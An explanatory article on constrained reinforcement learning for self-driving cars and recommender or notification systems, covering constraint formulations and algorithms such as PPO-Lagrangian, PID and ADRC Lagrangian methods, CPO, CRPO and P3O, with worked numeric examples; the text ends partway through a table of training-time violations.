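# Constrained reinforcement learning in autonomous driving and recommender systems: how it works and where it fails

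## What does it mean to put a hard limit on a learning system?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, called the cost, within a limit set by the designer. The cost might count collisions, notifications pushed to a phone or money spent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer who wants fewer collisions must subtract a penalty from the reward for each one and hope that the penalty is large enough. The constrained version lets the designer state the acceptable amount directly. Researchers have tried it on simulated cars and on the recommender systems that decide what people see in an app. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the designer writes the limit, and the most common formulation guarantees less than a hard limit would.

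### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each time step, a reinforcement learning system observes the state of its surroundings, such as the positions of nearby cars, and uses a policy to pick an action. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The surroundings then change, partly by chance, and the system receives a number called the reward. These steps repeat until the end of the episode, which might be a single drive or one visit to an app. Over many episodes, training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

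The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where π is the policy, r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and E is the average over everything random in the policy and the world. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% of its face value.

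The reward for a lane change may not come until dozens of steps later. Many algorithms therefore also train a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, so that they can credit a good action before the episode ends.

### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps all of this and adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d. The task becomes

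maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is called feasible, and the problem has a solution only if at least one feasible policy exists. It is safe to assume one exists when the limit is a quota of notifications, but much less safe when the limit is on collisions in traffic.

Eitan Altman set out the theory in 1999. When there are few states and actions and the designer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy within the limit. That policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose one route has a reward and a cost of 0, another has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, and the average cost must not exceed 1. Always taking the second route breaks the limit. Tossing a coin to choose the route gives an average reward of 5, the highest possible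 within the limit, but half of all episodes still have a cost of 2.

Linear programming does not scale to continuous steering or a catalogue of millions of videos. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early deep-learning method and used it to train neural-network policies with thousands of parameters to move simulated robots under limits of this kind. Most of the many algorithms that followed are either Lagrangian methods, which penalize cost with an adjustable weight, or trust-region methods, which keep each policy update small.

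### The formula for a car and for a video feed

For driving, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, filled in the formula with recorded traffic scenes from two datasets, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan. They replayed the scenes in a simulator whose background vehicles react to the learner's car. The terms are these:

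- The state holds 120 lidar-like readings of obstacles within 50 metres, 12 readings of the road's edges, the car's own motion and the next 10 waypoints on its route.
- The action is a pair of numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering.
- The reward at each step is the distance gained along the route, minus penalties for pointing the wrong way or drifting from the lane's centre. Arrival adds 10, and an episode that ends any other way loses 5.
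- The cost is 2 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, 2 for leaving the drivable area and otherwise 0.

Designers can also choose the cost values badly. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes a second simulated driving task with a flat cost of 10 for a collision, for leaving the road, for driving on the wrong side and for straying from the route. The paper warns against the common practice of assigning a higher cost to collisions than to lesser offences. The limit applies only to the cost as the designer defined it, so the car learns to drive off the road, which has a lower cost, instead of learning to avoid the collision.

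The video feed comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In the model of Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, an episode is one session in the app, the state is a representation of the user, and the action is the next video. The reward is watch time. The constraints are floors under the other responses, such as likes, follows and shares:

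maximise E[ total watch time ] subject to E[ total of response i ] ≥ Cᵢ for every other response i

A lower limit can be written as an upper limit by reversing the signs. Requiring at least 3 likes is the same as requiring the negative of the number of likes to be at most −3, so the formula still describes a CMDP.

Every view produces some watch time, but a user may go dozens of views without a like, so a single critic trained on the sum of these responses tends to lose the rare signal. Cai and colleagues gave each response its own critic, which also lets each response have its own discount factor. On one day of logged data, separate critics correlated better with actual session outcomes than a single critic did, by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. The gains are tiny, though the team regards 0.1% as significant at its scale.

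A system that sends notifications needs a ceiling on how many it sends. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022), from LinkedIn, models each user's sequence of notifications as an episode. The state includes the number sent in the past 24 hours, the action is to send or to hold back, and the reward counts visits to the site. Charging a cost of 1 for every notification sent, with d as the ceiling, would turn this model into a CMDP. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason for such a limit: a badly timed notification may lead the user to switch notifications off, and the loss is then permanent.

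### Four requirements that a limit can express

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Four kinds of requirement cover most of what matters for autonomous driving and recommender systems: a limit on the expected total cost, a limit at each step, a bound on the probability of any violation, and a condition that must hold with probability one.

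Two imaginary driving policies show how much these limits differ. Every episode lasts 100 steps, and each step off the road costs 1. Policy A stays on the road in 99 of every 100 episodes and spends all of the remaining episode off it, at a cost of 100. Policy B is off the road for exactly one step in every episode, chosen at random. Both average a cost of 1 per episode. The table omits the discount, and cₜ is the cost at step t.

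| Requirement | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total of at most 1 | E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ 1 | meets it | meets it |
| Expected cost of at most 0.01 at each step | E[ cₜ ] ≤ 0.01 for every t | meets it | meets it |
| At most a 1% chance of any cost | P( cₜ > 0 at some t ) ≤ 0.01 | meets it | breaks it |
| Total of at most 1, with probability one | P( Σₜ cₜ ≤ 1 ) = 1 | breaks it | meets it |
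| Never | P( cₜ = 0 at every t ) = 1 | breaks it | breaks it |

Under the standard CMDP in the first row, a rare disaster and a constant small lapse can count equally toward the limit. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts about 13% as much toward it as the same crash at the start.

The step-wise limit in the second row still applies to an average over episodes, and policy A passes it. The strict form limits the actual cost at every step of every run. Wachi and colleagues also let that limit vary over time, which suits roads where the speed limit changes.

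The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step, which the third row limits and which is often called a chance constraint, can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, which the first row limits. If a policy averages no more than 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, at most 1% of its episodes contain one. But a low probability does not guarantee an equally low average. Policy A has only a 1% chance of any unsafe step in an episode, yet it averages one per episode. A designer can therefore satisfy a chance constraint by setting a tight limit on the average, but this rules out some acceptable policies. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two formulations are not equivalent.

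A limit that must hold with probability one requires a different kind of policy from a limit that must hold only on average. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, built a toy problem with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If no episode may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5. If only the average must stay at 5, the best policy that depends only on the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is also 5, but about a third of its episodes exceed 5 units and about one in seven exceeds 10.

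The first of those policies has to keep count, because the surroundings look the same on the first move and on the sixth, and a policy without memory can't determine when to stop. Castellano and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. Wachi and colleagues use the same method to turn a limit on the total cost into a step-wise limit, under which the cost of each step must not exceed the remaining budget.

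### A limit of zero

The word "never" does have an exact expression inside the standard formula. Set d = 0 and make sure that the cost is never negative. An average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if the numbers are zero, apart from cases of probability zero, so

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] = 0

holds exactly when the policy incurs no cost at any step, with probability one. Discounting does no harm, because a cost shrunk to 13% of its size is still more than zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, rely on this to apply ordinary CMDP algorithms to requirements that allow no violation at all. They object to the custom of training safety-critical systems with a positive limit, such as the value of 25 used with the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium, on the ground that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable.

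The condition on the sign matters because a floor on likes, rewritten as a ceiling, has negative costs, so a session with many likes can offset a session with none. No choice of d turns a limit on this average into a guarantee about each session. The equation also defines only the target and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### Hard limits, soft limits and prices

From here on, a hard constraint is one that must hold in every run or at every step. A soft constraint can be violated for a penalty, or only has to hold on average. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Kushwaha and colleagues say the CMDP treats costs as hard constraints, because the optimiser may not trade them away for reward. Wagner and colleagues call a positive limit on expected cost soft, because individual episodes may exceed it. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more informative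 about what happens to a passenger or a user.

A plain penalty is softer still. The designer subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and sets no limit. If a crash subtracts 10 and each metre of progress adds 1, a manoeuvre that gains 11 metres by crashing raises the total reward by 1.

Live notification systems also use penalties. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also from LinkedIn, includes the volume of notifications in the reward as a penalty. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Douyin, a Chinese video app with over a billion users. It uses a single number to weigh expected user activity against expected annoyance, and operators can change that number without retraining. The system has no fixed budget of notifications, but a separate filter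 enforces two hard rules: the system makes no new decision for a set number of minutes after sending a notification, and none for a set period after the user has been active in the app. In a live test, the share of users who switched notifications off fell by 1.9%, but this average improvement doesn't limit how many notifications any one person receives in a day.

### During learning or afterwards

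A limit can apply only to the finished policy or also to the training that produces it. A system that learns by trial and error will make errors during training, and until it has experienced an unsafe outcome, it has little from which to learn what causes one. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by this distinction. Algorithms that limit an expected total usually aim for safety once training has converged. Of the 18 algorithms in their list that learn by interaction under such a limit, only one has a theoretical guarantee that also covers training. Methods that enforce a strict limit at every step usually have guarantees during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates this setting with planetary exploration and healthcare.

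Even "safe during learning" has a weaker and a stronger sense. Achiam and colleagues aim for the weaker one, in which every intermediate policy comes close to meeting its average limit. That would keep the typical harm during training under control, but it would not rule out individual crashes, as the stronger sense requires.

Simulation removes most of the danger from training a self-driving car, since a simulated crash damages nothing. Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, and they judge only the resulting policy. The assumption is reasonable as long as the simulator resembles the road. Recommender systems can avoid experimenting on people during training through offline learning, which uses recorded data and takes no new actions. The finished policy can still annoy users, and a system that keeps learning from live users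 explores by trying actions on them.

### Which requirement suits which harm

For collisions, the natural requirement is "never", written as a non-negative cost with a limit of zero. That limit may be impossible to meet, because other drivers also cause crashes. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's simulated tests, even the expert driver used as a reference averaged a cost of 0.16 per scene on the Waymo data and 0.07 on NuPlan. Where no policy can reach zero, a small bound on the probability of any collision in an episode is better. An average limit on total cost is the worst option, because many episodes without a collision can offset a catastrophic one.

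The right kind of limit depends on whether a budget is shared across users or applies to each one. If a platform can send three million notifications a day to a million users, an expected total of three per user works well, because individual excesses and shortfalls largely cancel. Minimums for likes or shares across a platform work the same way. But if each user is promised no more than three notifications a day, the limit must hold with probability one, and the policy or a filter must keep count. A robot's battery also needs a limit that holds on every mission. Wagner and colleagues use a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs down as an example in favor of the averaged limit, but a robot that meets its energy budget on average can still run out of power on many of its missions.

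## How do algorithms build a limit into training?

Training improves a neural-network policy through many small changes to its parameters θ. Each change follows the gradient ∇J, the direction that raises expected reward fastest. A gradient gives the direction in which to raise or lower a quantity but not the point at which to stop, so constrained algorithms must turn the limit d into a direction for the next step. Most of the methods in use date from 2017 to 2022, and researchers still use several of them as baselines for testing new algorithms in 2026.

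### A price on cost

Lagrangian methods subtract λ units of reward for every unit of cost and adjust λ, the multiplier, as training goes on. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the task as

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over θ of [ J(θ) − λ( C(θ) − d ) ]

where J(θ) is the expected total reward of the policy and C(θ) its expected total cost. For a fixed λ, the inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r. The outer minimisation sets λ. If the policy's cost is above the limit, a larger λ makes the whole expression smaller, so λ goes up. If the cost is below the limit, λ goes down, but never below zero, where it would start to pay the policy for causing harm. The solution is a saddle point, at which no change of policy raises the expression and no change of λ lowers it.

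In practice the algorithm alternates between two steps:

policy step: θ ← θ + α( ∇J(θ) − λ∇C(θ) )

multiplier step: λ ← max( 0, λ + β( C(θ) − d ) )

The step sizes α and β control how fast the policy and the multiplier change. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a price. It rises while the policy exceeds its limit, and a high final value means the policy gives up a lot of reward to keep cost down.

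### Fast or slow: a worked example

Suppose a car can drive a route fast, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.1, or slowly, for a reward of 6 and no cost. The designer limits the expected cost to 0.02. If the cost is the number of collisions per drive, fast driving causes an average of one collision every ten drives, and the limit allows two every hundred.

A car that drives fast in a fraction p of its drives earns a reward of 6 + 4p at a cost of 0.1p. The limit caps p at one fifth, which gives a reward of 6.8, the most that any policy within the limit can earn.

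With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, fast driving is worth 10 − 0.1λ and slow driving is worth 6, so the two are equal when λ = 40. Below 40 the learner always drives fast, and above 40 it always drives slowly, so a designer who fixes the penalty at any other value gets one extreme or the other. At exactly 40, every mix of fast and slow driving is worth 6, including the one that always drives fast and exceeds the limit fivefold, so even the right penalty does not select the right mix. Only the multiplier step does that, because it keeps changing λ until the cost equals the limit.

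The saddle point also shows up in the numbers. For each price, take the best value the learner can reach and add back λd, the allowance for cost within the limit:

| Price λ | Best choice | Value of the choice | Value plus 0.02λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fast | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | fast | 8 | 8.4 |
| 40 | any mix | 6 | 6.8 |
| 60 | slow | 6 | 7.2 |

The lowest entry in the last column is 6.8, which is also the reward of the best permitted mix. This match is called strong duality, and it justifies searching for a penalty weight. The weight is also the rate at which reward rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.03 would let the car drive fast in three drives out of ten and earn 7.2, a gain of 0.4, or 40 times the extra 0.01.

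In this example, λ starts at 0, β is 50, and the learner finds the best policy for each λ, driving fast in a tie. Fast driving exceeds the limit by 0.08, so each update adds 4 to λ. The first eleven policies drive fast, which raises λ to 44, and the car then slows down. Slow driving is 0.02 below the limit, so each update lowers λ by only 1. After four slow policies λ is back at 40 and the car speeds up again. From then on, one policy in five drives fast. Averaged over updates, the cost is 0.02 and the reward is 6.8, which are the correct values. But every fast policy has five times the permitted cost, and training may stop on one of them.

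Experiments on simulated robots show that a fixed penalty is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, it violated the constraint heavily, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Tessler's team set a limit of 25% on the average torque of six simulated robots and found that the right weight for one was wrong for another. A weight of 0.1 left a swimming robot at 33% torque, well over the limit, but held a running robot to 14% and reduced its reward to about zero. With an adjustable weight, the running robot earned a reward of 1,547 at 27% torque, slightly over the limit.

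### RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian

Tessler and colleagues' version, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), trains a single critic on the penalised reward r − λc. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest, so that the policy has time to adapt to one value of λ before λ changes much.

RCPO is meant to handle limits for which a critic cannot be trained directly, such as a limit on average torque or on the probability of failure. A critic learns by relating the value of one state to the value of the next, and that relation holds for discounted sums but not for every quantity that might be limited. RCPO therefore uses the discounted cost to guide the policy and adjusts the multiplier according to the original quantity, measured over whole episodes.

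Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit under two conditions. The step sizes must shrink at suitable rates, and every policy at which the discounted cost reaches a local minimum must also respect the limit. They illustrate the second condition with a robot that applies no torque, which satisfies any torque limit. A car in traffic may have no equivalent, since other drivers can hit a stationary car. The theorem does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one permitted, and it guarantees nothing about the policies during training.

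PPO-Lagrangian is the more common version today. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, credit it to a 2019 paper by Ray and colleagues. It combines the price with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can gain from one batch of experience. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the reward and the cost at each step.
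2. Use two critics to estimate the reward advantage and the cost advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's average in the same state.
3. Take several gradient steps on the estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost.
4. Raise or lower λ according to the average cost of the recorded episodes.

The third step depends on the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. PPO clips this ratio to a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not improve the objective until the next batch. For cost, the algorithm takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped estimates, so clipping cannot make an update look safer than it is.

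Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give a practical reason for keeping separate critics for reward and cost. A single critic trained on r − λc has to relearn its estimates whenever λ changes, whereas separate estimates stay valid whatever the value of λ. They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ. Without this division, when λ is 40, a cost term 40 times its normal size would dominate the gradient, and the resulting jump could destabilise training. With it, reward has a weight of 1/41 and cost 40/41.

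The designer still has to choose the starting penalty weight and its step size. A high starting weight is cautious but reduces reward. When Achiam and colleagues set it to 1,000 for a simple simulated robot, the robot stayed within its limit but lost a substantial part of its reward. Even a high starting weight may not prevent later violations, because the weight can fall while the policy stays within the limit and then rise too slowly when the policy learns a new, riskier way to earn reward.

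### Making the price respond faster

The plain multiplier is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already on its way down, and it begins to fall only after the cost has crossed the limit. Engineers call this integral control, and it is prone to overshoot. Stooke and colleagues took the remedy from the PID controller, a device found throughout industry, whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Their price has three parts:

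λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

- Δ is the current cost minus the limit.
- I is the running total of Δ, never allowed below zero.
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell.

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each part. With K_P and K_D at zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method.

In the car example, suppose the running total has brought the multiplier to 40 while the car drives fast in three drives out of five, at a cost of 0.06. Under the plain method, the learner is indifferent between fast and slow driving at 40, so it has no reason to slow down. With K_P = 100, the excess of 0.04 over the limit raises the multiplier by 4, and at 44 slow driving is better. If the car never drives fast, the proportional part becomes −2, the multiplier falls to 38, and fast driving is better again. The proportional part is zero only when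 the car drives fast in one drive out of five, so it pushes the learner towards that mix from both sides.

The plain method oscillates like a weight on a spring, and the proportional term adds friction. Stooke and colleagues derive this from the equations for the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. In the plain method, friction comes only from the curvature of the reward and cost functions. In the fast-or-slow example, both functions are linear in p, so there is no friction and a gradual learner would circle the solution indefinitely.

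The derivative part acts before a violation occurs. If the cost rises from 0.005 to 0.015 between two updates, it is still within the limit of 0.02, but the derivative part increases the multiplier. It does not respond to falling costs, so it never slows a recovery. The integral part remains necessary because the proportional and derivative parts are zero when the cost stays at the limit, so only the integral part can hold the multiplier at 40.

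All of this still depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right multiplier rises from 40 to 400, and a controller with the same gains takes far longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues counter this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient at every update, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two equal influence.

In January 2026, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that borrows another engineering technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It makes two changes. The first replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the policy's current cost and gradually falls to d. If the car starts at a steady cost of 0.1 and the rate parameter is 0.1 per update, the target is about 0.079 after ten updates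 and 0.023 after fifty. The Lagrange multiplier therefore no longer jumps at the start of training in response to a gap that the policy cannot close at once. In exchange, the designer has to tolerate violations early in training.

The second change is an observer, a small running calculation that estimates how much of the change in cost comes from anything other than the price, such as sampling noise or the policy's own search for reward. The method then sets the price to cancel that estimate. Written out in full, the resulting rule is

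λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(C − R) + (k₂ + ω)(C′ − R′) + ωk₁ ∫(C − R) − R″

where R is the moving target, a prime marks a rate of change, k₁ and k₂ are gains and ω is the speed of the observer. The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral control of the distance from the target, so the rule is less of a break with PID than its name suggests. The new elements are the moving target and the link between the three gains through ω. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues themselves prove that PID is a special case.

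They also derive a minimum ω above which the observer is stable, and prove that it then estimates disturbances with less error than pure integral control. The minimum depends on bounds on how strongly and quickly the disturbances can vary, and someone training a neural network rarely knows those bounds in advance. The theorem describes how well the controller tracks its target, so it does not guarantee that any particular policy stays within d.

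Belouadah and colleagues' algorithm, CSPO, achieves a similar result by keeping the slow multiplier and adding a temporary penalty whenever the cost is above the limit. The penalty is proportional to the excess and inversely proportional to the square of the cost function's steepness, so the policy takes a larger step where cost changes slowly and a smaller one where a slight change in behaviour has a large effect. The penalty is zero within the limit, so it leaves the original solution unchanged.

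### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian method lets the policy exceed the limit, then increases the penalty for doing so. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to choose each update so that the new policy is within the limit from the start. This is difficult because nobody knows whether a new policy is within the limit until it runs.

Achiam and colleagues start from an exact identity. The difference in cost between a new policy and an old one equals the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount. The average runs over the states that the new policy visits, which are unknown. CPO replaces them with the states that the old policy visited, for which it has data, and does the same for reward. The resulting estimates are called surrogates. They are accurate as long as the two policies behave alike, so CPO confines each update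 to a trust region:

maximise the surrogate reward

subject to surrogate cost ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the action probabilities of the new and old policies in the states the old policy visited.

For a network with thousands of parameters even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO simplifies it by treating reward and cost as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic function. Write x for the change in the parameters, g for the reward gradient, b for the cost gradient and e for the current cost minus the limit. The problem is then

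maximise g·x subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ

where the matrix H records how sensitive the policy's behaviour is to each combination of parameters. The solution has the form

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹( g − λb )

μ scales the step to fit the trust region, and λ again sets how heavily cost is penalized. But CPO computes λ from scratch at every update, using only the current gradients and the current distance to the limit. When there is only one limit, a formula gives both μ and λ directly.

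For example, suppose there are two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so the step can be at most 1 long. Reward increases equally with both parameters, and cost increases only with the second.

| Current cost | Step chosen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below the limit | (0.87, 0.5) | uses up the slack and gains reward |
| at the limit | (1, 0) | gains reward at constant cost |
| 0.6 above the limit | (0.8, −0.6) | returns to the limit and still gains reward |
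| 2 above the limit | (0, −1) | reduces cost as far as one step can |

In the last row, no step within the trust region can reach the limit, so the problem has no solution. CPO then takes a recovery step, moving as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest, regardless of the effect on reward. In every case, the algorithm checks the proposed step against the recorded data and shortens it until the surrogate conditions hold. Inverting H would be impractical for a large network, so CPO approximates the products it needs with an iterative method.

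CPO's guarantee is a bound on the cost of each new policy:

C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The bound covers every update, which no Lagrangian method offers, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is 1,400 times ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is empty as soon as ε is greater than about 0.07. The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves the trust-region problem exactly, whereas the practical version relies on straight-line approximations and a finite sample of episodes.

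Achiam and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They describe a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one is, but its steps would be too small to be useful when γ is close to 1. For a safety margin, they instead train a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. CPO adds this probability to the cost it constrains, so near misses count against the limit before any harm occurs.

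Later trust-region methods modify this approach. Belouadah and colleagues describe two of them, PCPO and C-TRPO. PCPO first takes the best step for reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the limit. C-TRPO changes the measure of distance so that the trust region shrinks near the limit. SB-TRPO adapts the approach to problems that permit no violation.

### Switching between reward and cost

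*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) presents a method that does not use a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm, Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization, estimates the current policy's cost before each update. If the estimate is at most d + η, where d is the limit and η is a small tolerance, the algorithm takes a step to raise reward. Otherwise it takes a step to lower cost. When there are several limits, it picks any one that the policy exceeds and takes a step to lower the corresponding cost. The initial policy can exceed the limits, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can perform the steps.

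CRPO goes back to improving reward at the first update after the policy returns to the limit. A Lagrangian method may go on penalising cost for many more updates, because its multiplier takes time to fall.

In the fast-or-slow example, suppose the tolerance η is 0.005 and each step changes the share of fast drives by 0.05. Starting from slow driving, the share rises to 0.25, where the cost of 0.025 is within the tolerance. The next step raises the share to 0.30, where the cost of 0.03 is too high, so the following step returns it to 0.25. The policy alternates between these two shares for the rest of training, and even at 0.25, which CRPO accepts, the cost exceeds the true limit by the tolerance.

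At the end, CRPO returns a policy picked at random from all those it accepted, rather than the last one. The theorem applies to this random choice. After T updates, both the shortfall in reward and the average excess over the limit are, with high probability, at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving the bound takes four times as many updates. For the Lagrangian method that Xu and colleagues use as a comparison, the best bound on the violation known at the time was proportional to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it took sixteen times as many.

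The proof covers problems small enough to list every state and action. It also extends to networks with a single hidden layer, but with an error that shrinks only slowly as the network widens. Both versions require accurate cost estimates. In the small-problem version, each of the T updates needs roughly T rounds of critic training. If a noisy estimate puts the cost below the threshold when it is really above, the algorithm takes a full step towards more reward when it should be reducing the cost.

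### Charging only for the excess

A fixed penalty fails in the fast-or-slow example because it applies to all cost, including cost that the limit permits. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it only to the excess. Their algorithm, P3O, minimises

( −surrogate reward ) + κ max( 0, surrogate cost − d )

and clips both surrogates as PPO does. Up to scaling, this is the whole method for one limit, and each further limit adds another term of the same kind.

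With κ = 50, the car gains 4 units of reward for each unit increase in p while p is below one fifth. Above one fifth, a penalty of 50 × 0.1 = 5 per unit turns that gain into a net loss of 1, so the best choice is exactly one fifth. An ordinary penalty of 50 on all cost would make the car drive slowly every time. With κ = 30, the penalty above one fifth is only 3 per unit, which is less than the gain of 4, so the car drives fast every time and breaks the limit.

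The penalty factor κ must therefore be high enough. Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions once κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which is 40 in the example. At exactly 40 there is again a tie, this time between all mixes from one fifth upwards, so a designer would want a margin. This threshold is finite, whereas a smooth penalty such as the square of the excess matches the constrained problem exactly only as its weight grows without bound.

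But nobody knows the largest multiplier in advance, and a very high κ allows larger errors. Like CPO, P3O evaluates the new policy on the states that the old one visited, and the worst-case error from this substitution grows in proportion to κ. The algorithm can raise κ step by step within each update, up to a ceiling. Alternatively, it can put the advantages of every task on a common scale. With this scaling, a single fixed κ worked well across the simulated tasks that the team tried.

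Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a penalty has no effect until the policy crosses the limit. Their variant, IP3O, replaces the penalty's sharp corner at the limit with a smooth curve that rewards lower cost even before the policy reaches the limit. The reward levels off as cost falls further, because too strong an incentive would make the policy overcautious. This can easily happen in the fast-or-slow example. With a penalty factor of 50 and the curve's shape parameter set to 1, the car would never drive fast. With the shape parameter at 0.001, it would drive fast just under one time in five.

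### Which methods are still in use, and what they promise

Belouadah and colleagues chose eleven baselines for their 2026 comparison on simulated robots, including PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method, CPO and P3O. Hazra and colleagues used the same four a year earlier. Neither group used RCPO or CRPO. RCPO is now mainly a source of ideas, since PPO-Lagrangian does much the same thing with a separate critic for cost. The simpler methods remain in use partly because earlier tests found that they perform about as well as trust-region methods, or better, without the computationally demanding matrix calculations.

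Lagrangian methods usually also need a strictly safe policy to exist, meaning one whose cost is below the limit by some margin. In the example, slow driving is such a policy. Without one, there may be no finite value for the Lagrange multiplier to converge to.

All the guarantees in the table apply to expected cost. Unlike a shield, these methods do not check individual actions before the car carries them out.

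| Method | What it needs | What it promises | What the promise covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy; no local minimum of discounted cost outside the limit | convergence to a policy within the limit, though not necessarily the best one | the end of training |
| PPO-Lagrangian | a starting price and a step size for it; a critic for cost | a policy within the limit if training converges; no bound for neural networks in practice | the end of training |
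| PID Lagrangian | three gains | damped swings in cost, shown for an idealised system | no individual update; the limit holds only if training settles |
| ADRC Lagrangian | two gains, an observer speed above a minimum, a rate for the moving target | smaller error in estimating disturbances than integral control | the controller's tracking, not the cost of any policy |
| CPO | gradients of reward and cost, the matrix H, a recovery step | cost of at most d plus a worst-case margin | every update, if solved exactly |
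| CRPO | accurate cost estimates and a tolerance | reward shortfall and violation that shrink as 1/√T | the average of the accepted updates |
| P3O | a penalty factor at least as large as the largest multiplier | the same solution as the constrained problem, with an error that grows with the factor | every update, if solved exactly on the new policy's own states |

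## Why do policies break their limits while they learn?

Most of the guarantees described so far apply only after training. During training, simulated robots often spend most of their time over the limit. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the ADRC method, counted how often this happens when PPO learns with each of three rules for the multiplier. In the CarButton task, a small wheeled robot must press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. In CarCircle, it drives around a circle without crossing a boundary. The cost limit was 25 per episode. The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

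| Task | Multiplier rule | Training episodes over the limit | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | plain Lagrangian | 89.8% ± 19.4 | 84.1 |
| CarButton | PID | 85.1% ± 16.7 | 69.0 |
| CarButton | ADRC | 50.2% ± 17.1 | 34.2 |
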